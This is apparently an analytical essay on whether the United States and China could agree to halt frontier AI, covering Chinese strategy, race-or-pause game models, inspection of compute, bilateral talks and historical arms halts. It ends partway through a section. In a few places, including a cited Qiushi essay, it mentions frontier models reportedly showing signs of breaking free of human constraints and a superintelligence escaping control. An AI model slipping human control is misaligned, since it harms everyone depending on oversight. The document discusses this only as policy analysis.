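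Theft is the hardest case to model because diffusion in Gan's equation is gradual, while a spy who copied the leader's weights would close the gap in a day. A halt makes a stolen model more valuable, because it stays at the frontier for as long as the leader is paused. During a race it would be out of date within months. But companies in a race have little time to improve their security, and each new model they build is more dangerous if stolen, which is partly why Parrack and the AI Futures Project want them to slow down. Even with stolen weights, China would be short of chips to run the model widely and train its successor, so America would still lead in compute after losing its lead in models.

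## Whether China is racing, and how it has answered calls to slow down

In Gan's simulations, the follower races regardless of what the leader does. That is an assumption about what China's leaders and developers want, and it has to be checked against what officials say, the rules they make, and what the state and companies fund. Spending is probably the best evidence, because money spent on robots can't also go into training runs. Speeches are the weakest evidence, especially those meant for foreigners.

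### What the state plans and pays for

China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which Matheny cited to the Senate in 2023, comes from its 2017 national plan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they treat AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries. The 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, science, education and government services. China's army and security agencies have also long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

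Chan had set out the argument on 9 March in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese developers mostly compete on other things:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese laboratories try to get more out of few chips. Many of their models run only a small part of the network for each word. DeepSeek found a cheaper way for a model to look back over a long text, which Zhipu (now Z.AI) adopted, and Moonshot built a model design that handles about a million words or word fragments at once at much lower cost.
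- **Adoption.** Many Chinese companies give their models away. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face have overtaken downloads of American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
- **Physical integration.** Chinese companies put AI into cars, drones and robots. Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

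Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing still wants to lead the world in AI but expects the leader to be the country whose systems are most widely used, not necessarily the one with the most powerful model. *Chinas AI takes off* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, finds that China is strongest at deploying AI in robotics, autonomous driving and smart manufacturing.

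The spending largely fits this picture. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The Chinese state has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, and Chan names robots and other "embodied AI" as one of its key targets. Chinese companies are not spending as much as the American companies racing to AGI, though they might if they could buy the chips.

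China's largest effort goes into the chips themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Chan makes the same comparison for China, but for a programme to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls. This evidence is ambiguous, because a country would need a secure supply of chips either to put AI in all its factories or to race for superintelligence later if it can't buy what it needs today.

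Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group that follows Chinese politics, rejects the view that the Communist Party cares only about AI applications. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into working systems at scale. If the work is divided like this, the system as a whole could pursue AGI even though state plans barely mention it, so the plans are weak evidence that China isn't pursuing it. But the article's evidence that the Party now considers AGI necessary includes a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, who doesn't speak for the Party.

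### What the laboratories want

According to Chan, developers in China talk about AGI less than developers in America do, but Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba are exceptions. In September 2025 Wu called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so he also had a commercial reason to predict that AI would become enormous.

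By November 2026 some Chinese developers were openly discussing recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they may expect to sell AI that does the work of skilled employees, and see little reason to fear it or to think the race has a finish line. They could still build superintelligence without planning to, since a model that trains itself might keep improving.

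The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. If so, the company is not holding back by choice, and this is better evidence than any statement of its aims. Egypt Independent reported that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has said the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening", and that experts point to a lack of advanced chips and capital. Tang might want more government support, but he probably meant what he said, because admitting that his products are falling behind is bad advertising.

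### Rules on release

China began regulating chatbots before America did. In spring 2023 Ezra Klein wrote in The New York Times that China's draft rules were "much more restrictive" than anything the United States or Europe was imagining, so he doubted there was a race. Robert Wright drew on this point in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* to argue against using China as a reason to rush.

The final rules took effect in August 2023. Besides the political limits on a model's answers, they require providers to register the algorithm and complete a security assessment for any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, but how much that matters will depend on what the new law covers.

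The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without releasing it there, and they don't limit how much compute a training run can use or whether one model can be used to build the next. If AI research accelerates, the dangerous work will happen inside the laboratories, where these rules don't apply.

Wright thought in 2023 that the restrictions might be meant to keep research under central control rather than to slow it down, though he added that central control tends to slow progress anyway. Since then Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier while following these rules, so the rules can't have slowed them very much.

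The rules give Beijing a list of the main models, officials who test them, and companies that are used to waiting for permission. If Chinese leaders decided to slow down, they could probably do it faster than Washington, where Congress would first have to pass a law. But the rules aren't evidence that Chinese leaders want to slow down.

Chinese leaders' best-documented fears about AI are political. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI in an essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime. He wanted China to speed up building a system to manage these risks. Someone whose job is to prevent subversion will naturally worry about what AI lets people do and say, and censorship and registration address that worry without slowing research. A superintelligence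 that escaped human control would threaten the Party too, but a minister could warn about subversion without believing in that danger.

### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the dangers of AI by a writer who signed as Qing Yuan. It began with familiar dangers, such as faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan called it more alarming that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that no country could handle such risks alone.

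According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay appeared in Chinese in a journal that explains Party thinking to officials, so it is better evidence of what the Party takes seriously than a speech at an international conference.

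jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the part of the essay containing the warning as a separate article, so the editors evidently didn't regard the passage as a mistake, though that doesn't make it policy.

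The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. The writer complains that countries need years to agree on a technical standard while AI changes from day to day. To close that gap, the writer proposes making rules faster, with better tools for finding risks, tracing software flaws and spotting fakes, but doesn't call for slower AI development. The writer also wants regulators to leave industry "reasonable" room to experiment, draw red lines that nobody may cross, and make sure that AI always stays under human control, but doesn't say where the red lines should be.

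Because the great powers distrust each other, the essay also proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects than frontier AI, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It blames the distrust on "certain countries" that keep adding export controls and form small clubs outside the United Nations.

A long passage on inequality between countries cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. A global halt would freeze that distribution unless it let poorer countries catch up. Beijing presents itself as the champion of those countries, so it would have trouble defending such a halt even if it privately welcomed one.

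Xi Jinping has spoken about control in more general terms. At the World AI Conference in July 2026 he offered four principles, quoted in the Qiushi essay. The first was openness and development driven by innovation, and the second was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI "safe and controllable". He met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting. Keeping humans involved in those decisions limits how armies use AI, but not how powerful a model anyone may train.

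### How Beijing answered Amodei

In his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and the Chinese response was mostly about the chips. Asked about the essay at a regular press conference two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In his published answer, he did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

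Stan reported a harsher response from the commerce ministry, which he said called the essay further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony, but that remark was probably about something else. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the ministry spoke some days before the essay appeared, when it rejected as groundless American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models. So the government's direct answer to Amodei was a fairly mild one from the foreign ministry, and the harsh language came from the state press.

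In an editorial, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Its reporters counted 12 mentions of China and picked out Amodei's prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that this contradicted Amodei's appeal for cooperation.

Others suggested a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that cheap open models from China compete with Anthropic's. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that when a company describes AI as decisive for national security, the company comes to count as "strategic infrastructure". According to Liu, that makes the company more important to policymakers, raises the barriers to entry and increases its valuation. American critics of regulation say much the same about Anthropic.

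Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to slow down while it kept running. Anthropic did delay a training run in November, though probably too briefly to change his mind. In the same article, Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat those countries, and so assume that any country that gets ahead will push them down.

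Most of these complaints are about Amodei's terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if America kept restricting China's access to compute. An offer that applied equally to both countries would avoid that problem, so rejecting Amodei's plan doesn't show that Beijing would reject every slowdown. But the responses contain no Chinese counteroffer. If Beijing had wanted a slowdown on fairer terms, September would have been a good time to propose one, because the heads of four American laboratories were already in favour.

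Later in the autumn, China's tone softened a little. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), written after a summit between Trump and Xi in late September, the state magazine Beijing Review asked whether the two countries could learn to compete and cooperate without ending up in permanent confrontation. The article, the Qiushi essay and the Shenzhen meeting are three signs in two months that Beijing wants to talk about AI risk, but none amounts to support for a pause.

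### Would China ease off if America did?

Some people believe that China is content to follow, and would ease off if America did. Wright compared America to the canary in a coal mine, with China a few paces back, watching whether it survives. The Chinese state's emphasis on applications fits this view, and may be sincere. American Affairs warns Americans against assuming that China is settling for less, because the state may have made a "potentially well-founded judgment" about where AI's long-run benefits will come from.

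Others think China would race if it had the chips. Chan gives some support to both views, attributing the Chinese approach partly to policy and partly to shortages of compute and capital. China produces plenty of its own electricity. In 2025 it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, and over four years it added as much as the entire American grid. But its laboratories are short of chips, which America restricts, and their use of rented and smuggled chips suggests that they want more.

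The chip explanation therefore fits the laboratories better. DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want AGI, Zhipu is working on self-training, and Moonshot uses whatever chips it can get. The government's intentions are less clear. It probably isn't racing to superintelligence today, but that doesn't mean it would stop if America did. AI Plus needs better models whether or not OpenAI is building them. Chinese companies would also still face competition from each other. An American halt might even make them keener to compete, because a company that had expected to come second could now come first.

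If America halted alone, Chinese developers would most likely carry on unless Beijing told them to stop, and Beijing has given no sign that it would. They might still slow down, though not by choice, because they would lack American models to learn from.

The emphasis on applications is more encouraging for a joint halt. A government that mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and cars would give up much less by not training stronger models than one whose main goal is superintelligence, since today's models would take years to deploy fully. A threshold that covered robot models would restrict one of China's priorities, but one that applied only to the largest general models might not affect China much until its own laboratories caught up.

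Several developments over the next year or two could show which explanation of China's behaviour is right:

| What to watch | If China follows by choice | If chips hold China back |
|---|---|---|
| New chips, from Huawei or from legal American sales | Companies use most of them to run AI in products | Laboratories use most of them for bigger training runs |
| State funding | It stays with robots, industry and public services | It moves to frontier laboratories as chips become available |
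| A long American slowdown | Laboratories cut their spending on frontier research | Laboratories keep spending or spend more |

Chip supply should provide the earliest evidence. Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, but Huawei links hundreds of its own to compensate. If the supply grows but the largest Chinese training runs don't, the shortage was not the main reason for holding back.

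An American slowdown would be the most direct test of whether China is racing, but the pace of Chinese progress would be easy to misread. Chinese models would improve more slowly whether the companies were racing or only keeping up, because there would be less to copy. Their spending on their own research would be a better guide, since companies that wanted to race would need to do more of it once they had nobody to learn from, and those only keeping up could do less. Anthropic's six-week delay is much too short to show such a change.

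The promised legislation is also worth watching. If Chinese regulators start to limit training runs, or laboratories' use of AI to build its successors, they will have accepted a sacrifice that the present rules don't require.

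## Whether both countries could stop and check on each other

If Washington and Beijing agreed to a halt, each would worry that the other was still training stronger models in secret. How hard it would be to keep the agreement depends on what each government thinks it could gain by cheating. Gan illustrates this with a game in which two countries each decide whether to stop or race. The numbers show what one of them gets, and higher is better:

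| | The other country stops | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so each country races whatever it expects the other to do. Each gets 1.0, but would have got 2.5 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a treaty is hopeless usually have something like it in mind.

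To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and splits control equally between countries that make the same choice. Gan then subtracts 0.8 for racing and 0.2 for stopping. A catastrophe would destroy everything either country values, and its probability is 10% if both stop, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. A country that races alone therefore gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan concedes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence.

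Changing one assumption produces a different game. Suppose that one country racing is as dangerous as two, so that the probability of catastrophe is 40% if anyone races. Gan's formula then gives:

| | The other country stops | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| This country races | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Each country now does best by matching the other's choice to stop or race. Mutual stopping and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on what each government expects the other to do. Each can stop out of self-interest if it thinks that winning alone would be too dangerous and believes that the other thinks so too. If a race between both countries carried an 80% risk, a country would do better to stay out even while its rival raced.

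The ranking also affects how good the inspections have to be. If either country would gain by cheating, inspections have to catch it often enough to deter it. Inspections are a lot easier if both countries would rather stop, because they only have to reassure each country that the other has stopped.

### What decides whether stopping pays

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe competitors who skimp on safety to finish first. In their model, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely, so openness may not calm the race.

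*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a ban on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. A loss of control costs both countries C, which can be greater than 1 because the harm of extinction would outweigh the benefit of winning.

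The model also includes a measure of uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, a small advantage in capability almost settles who wins, so cutting corners on safety helps a lot. At σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a country's odds of winning by 4.5. At σ = 0.2, it multiplies them by only 2.1. A country whose rival has paused should pause too if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · q − 1

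where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For two evenly matched countries, q is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the other does, when C is at least | Pause even if the other races, when C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, each country races if it thinks losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it thinks losing control would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, it pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. When the prize is smaller or the race is less predictable, pausing becomes attractive even if losing control would be only half as bad.

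Much of the political disagreement is about these quantities. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" in effect puts W close to 1. Someone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone would put C far above 9 and would pause regardless of what China did. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some people in the Chinese Communist Party have raised their estimate of C, though it doesn't show by how much.

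A country that is behind will pause only at a higher C. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader would pause even if its rival kept racing once C reached about 1.4, but the follower would join it only once C reached 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops and the follower races, as American opponents of a halt predict. Above 3.6, both stop, and neither has to trust the other's good intentions.

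In Scott Alexander's dialogue, the supporter of a pause argued the opposite, that China has more reason to stop because it is losing. The two views differ about what a pause does. In the model, two countries that pause still build superintelligence later, with perfect safety, and the leader probably still wins, so a follower that agrees to pause gives up its best chance of winning. If a pause kept everyone from winning, the follower would have more reason to favor it.

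Assuming perfect safety also makes pausing look better than it would be in practice, because no pause could remove all the risk. But the 15% risk is low by the standards of people who want a halt. At a 50% risk, evenly matched countries would each pause if the other did, even if losing control of AI were no worse than coming second in a winner-takes-all race.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, so a ban may be closer than people assume. They cite opinion polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up. This evidence is mostly Western, and little of it concerns the present leaders of America or China. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. But the paper's main result doesn't depend on that trend. It shows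 that self-interest can favour either a joint halt or a race, depending on beliefs which governments could change.

### Plan A and its inspectors

Any halt that depends on trust needs a way to check compliance. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when models match top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and researchers open their work to scrutiny.

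The dates depend on a lot of restraint before the pause begins. If AI research accelerated before 2029 as fast as in the group's 18-month example, the two governments would have to agree much sooner or miss their chance.

The main methods of checking differ in what they could detect and in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
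| Declared compute | What each country says it has, and where | Anything left off the list | High, since companies know what they own |
| Chip counts | Chips that factories made but nobody declared | Older chips with poor sales records | Partial, and lower for chips made in China |
| Inspected data centres | Large forbidden training runs at known sites | Hidden sites and small experiments | High for counting machines, low for checking what they compute |

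Once a country has signed a declaration listing its data centres, the discovery of a large unlisted one is strong evidence of cheating, though the declaration alone isn't enough to detect it.

Counting chips is a promising way to check compliance because only a few factories make advanced chips. But starting now would be difficult because smugglers have already moved many American chips into China without a reliable record. China also makes its own chips, and a count that missed 1% of the 750,000 that Huawei expects to make in 2026 would leave out 7,500. That is far fewer than a frontier developer uses, but enough for useful experiments.

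Both countries would presumably keep selling access to their existing models during a halt, so most of their chips would stay busy. Inspectors in a data centre would need records of what the machines had been doing to tell permitted work from forbidden training. They would also have trouble detecting progress that needs few chips, such as a more efficient training method, which is presumably why Plan A also requires open research.

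The employees who signed the July letter asked Washington to back work on such tools, which suggests the tools aren't ready. Governments could probably exchange declarations and admit inspectors within months of a decision, but developing checks on training that both sides trust would take longer.

Governments might refuse even good verification tools. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. A map of an adversary's data centres, for example, would be useful in a war. An inspector who knows enough about a training run to judge whether it is legal may also learn how to repeat it. If Chinese developers get much of their progress from American work, inspections could help them catch up. Beijing, for its part, might have to show inspectors chips it obtained despite American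 export controls.

One way round this is to use inspectors from other countries, or equipment that reports only whether a training run stayed within the limit. Both governments would then have to trust the inspectors or the equipment. Such a system would reveal much less than open research does, so it would also miss more.

### How long an agreement could last

A joint halt would reduce risk more than a halt by one country, mainly because it could last longer. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause that both countries use for safety research cuts that risk to 27%, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29%. If the leader paused alone for longer than that, the follower would overtake it. A joint pause could last longer, cutting the risk to 7% at 24 months and 2.3% at 36 months. Without Gan's assumption that the first country to finish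 ends the danger from both, a 24-month joint pause would leave the risk at 79%.

Gan then uses the payoffs from the first table to ask how long such an agreement could hold. Both countries pay for monitoring in advance. If one of them secretly restarts and the monitors discover it in time, the other restarts too and both race. A cheat who is caught therefore gets 1.0, one who escapes gets 3.2, and a country that keeps its word gets 2.5, all before the cost of monitoring. With a probability p of being caught, cheating doesn't pay if

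1.0 · p + 3.2 · (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. Monitoring doesn't have to be anywhere near perfect to deter a government that thinks this way.

But the discovery has to come before the cheat catches up. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, according to Gan's earlier model of catching up. Monitoring that produces one finding every 31 months on average would then be enough.

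The follower needs less time the longer the pause has lasted. Neither country has improved its models, so the gap between them is the same. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months and the speed at which they could do research every year. A secret programme that begins two years into the pause starts with four times the research speed of one that begins on the first day. Inspectors have less time to find it, so they have to search harder, and that costs more:

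| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will maintain the agreement once it is worth less than that. This happens after 18.9 months, when a country that cheated would need only 6.9 months to catch up.

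Gan finds two ways to make the agreement last longer. The first is to also commit both countries to the same safety research, with inspectors checking that they do it. This makes stopping safer and therefore more valuable, and moves the limit to 25.5 months. The second is to halve the cost of monitoring, which moves the limit to 31.8 months. By then, so little of Gan's 36-month pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

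The limit falls from 18.9 months to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after it discovers cheating, and to 10.9 if it needs two. A laboratory whose researchers had left during the halt might well need more than two months. Beijing would also have to worry about secret American work. Gan assumes that an American programme would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead, however late it began. If growing compute shortened that time as well, the limit would be 12.4 months.

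The limit also depends on how much research China does for itself. Parrack's estimates of compute suggest a catch-up time of seven or eight months instead of 12. In Gan's version with a catch-up time of 7.6 months, the agreement lasts only 2.5 months, and with a catch-up time of six months it never starts. An agreement between nearly equal countries therefore needs much cheaper monitoring. At half the cost, it could start even if a cheat needed only 4.4 months to catch up.

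The cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. In the main example, the agreement fails from the first day if monitoring costs about 75% more than Gan assumes. If governments consider the harm from revealing secrets nearly as great as the cost of the inspections themselves, the agreement never starts. An inspection method that revealed less would therefore reduce this harm and make the treaty easier to sign.

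Deterrence is also a low standard. A government that cheated despite a 32% chance of discovery would get away with it 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require monitoring six times as intense at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay for. American senators asked to approve a treaty might not accept those odds, even if an economist assured them that a government wouldn't gain on average by cheating.

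Very high risks can make cheating harder to deter. When Gan replaces the risks in the table with those from the simulations, an open race at the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join that race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. As safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, the threat becomes believable, and the agreement can work from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

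All these limits, including month 18.9, come from invented payoffs, so they are too unreliable to plan a treaty around. The mechanism behind them is more convincing. As long as the number of chips keeps growing, the same secret programme becomes faster and more dangerous every month, even if both countries appear to have stopped. At Gan's rate of growth, compute would increase about a thousandfold during the five years of Plan A's pause, and research with the same models would be about 32 times as fast.

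A halt that long would therefore probably have to limit new chips as well as training. In Gan's equations, the time a cheat needs would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. But China's government wants chips to run AI in factories and hospitals, and American companies have committed enormous sums to data centres, so a limit on chips would be a much bigger sacrifice for both countries than a limit on the largest training runs.

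### What the governments have agreed

No agreement between America and China so far involves inspectors. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries decided to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Although this is a good reason for America to attend, it also gives China a reason to say as little as possible.

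China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust as one of the main obstacles. Meanwhile, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

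After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the reports would contain.

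The Chinese negotiators apparently saw the same gap. One of them said that time had been short and that the two countries planned to work on specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with Chinese state television. The post suggested that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also proposed rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly and with what information, and on the consequences of not reporting.

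Those definitions would be useful for a halt too, because two countries can't stop at a dangerous level of capability until they agree on what that level is. But a channel for incidents relies on each country to report its own failures, so while it might be useful if an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and Beijing wanted American help, it wouldn't reveal a training run that Beijing wanted to hide.

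On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

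It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. Abiri's 24 November article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November may have taken its place. Xi told Trump there that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention any result from the dialogue.

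The meeting's most definite result was an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. Bessent said that US-China competition wouldn't affect it. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

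The understanding about military decisions would be very hard to check because it concerns what happens inside each country's chain of command. In his Caixin article, Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Those talks would deal more directly with the laboratories' work, but a rule about release wouldn't limit what companies build and use internally.

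Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing there on a list of incidents that each country must report would be a modest step, but it would give them an AI commitment specific enough for each to catch the other breaking it.

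## What happened when countries halted other technologies

No country has halted frontier AI, so every estimate of what a halt would do comes from arguments and models. But governments and scientists have halted other work that they considered dangerous or wrong. In five well-known cases, we can see what rivals did next, whether anyone could check on them, and what those who stopped first lost.

### Biological weapons

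By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The American programme had succeeded after 25 years of effort when President Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969, though no treaty required him to. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile and kept only defensive research, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

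The Soviet Union seemed to follow. It had opposed a British proposal for a treaty but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, and it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. At the same time, it was starting a massive expansion of its own programme, which became by far the largest in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

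The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments couldn't prove otherwise. The proof came from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. When America and Britain protested the next year, a scientist brought the official denial to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who told the scientist that "none of what is written here is true", according to a 2013 University of Maryland presentation. The defectors and other scientists who talked could describe only the part of the programme that posed as civilian research. The defence ministry ran the larger part in strict secrecy, according to the weapons expert Zilinskas.

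Soviet officials also cheated partly because they thought America was cheating. They wrongly believed it was still making anthrax weapons, and appear to have increased their own production as a result, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). So even a genuine halt may not reassure a rival that cannot check it. If American laboratories stopped training new models, Chinese officials might suspect that the work was continuing in secret.

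Yet America lost very little by giving up biological weapons. The National Security Council had overwhelmingly agreed that they were unnecessary, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), and America still had its nuclear weapons. Critics of the programme had also argued that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap alternative to the nuclear bomb, which was a reason to stop even if the Soviet Union carried on. Jason Matheny had a similar worry about AI in 2023, that rivals would steal dangerous American models.

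Anyone who fears that China would sign an agreement and cheat can point to this case. But two decades of cheating gave the Soviet Union no lasting advantage, partly because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. The weapons could still have killed enormous numbers of people in a war, so America was also lucky.

### Nuclear tests

America, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests for almost three years without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests and just before America began one. America and Britain went ahead with their tests and the Soviet Union resumed its own, but by early November all three had stopped. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

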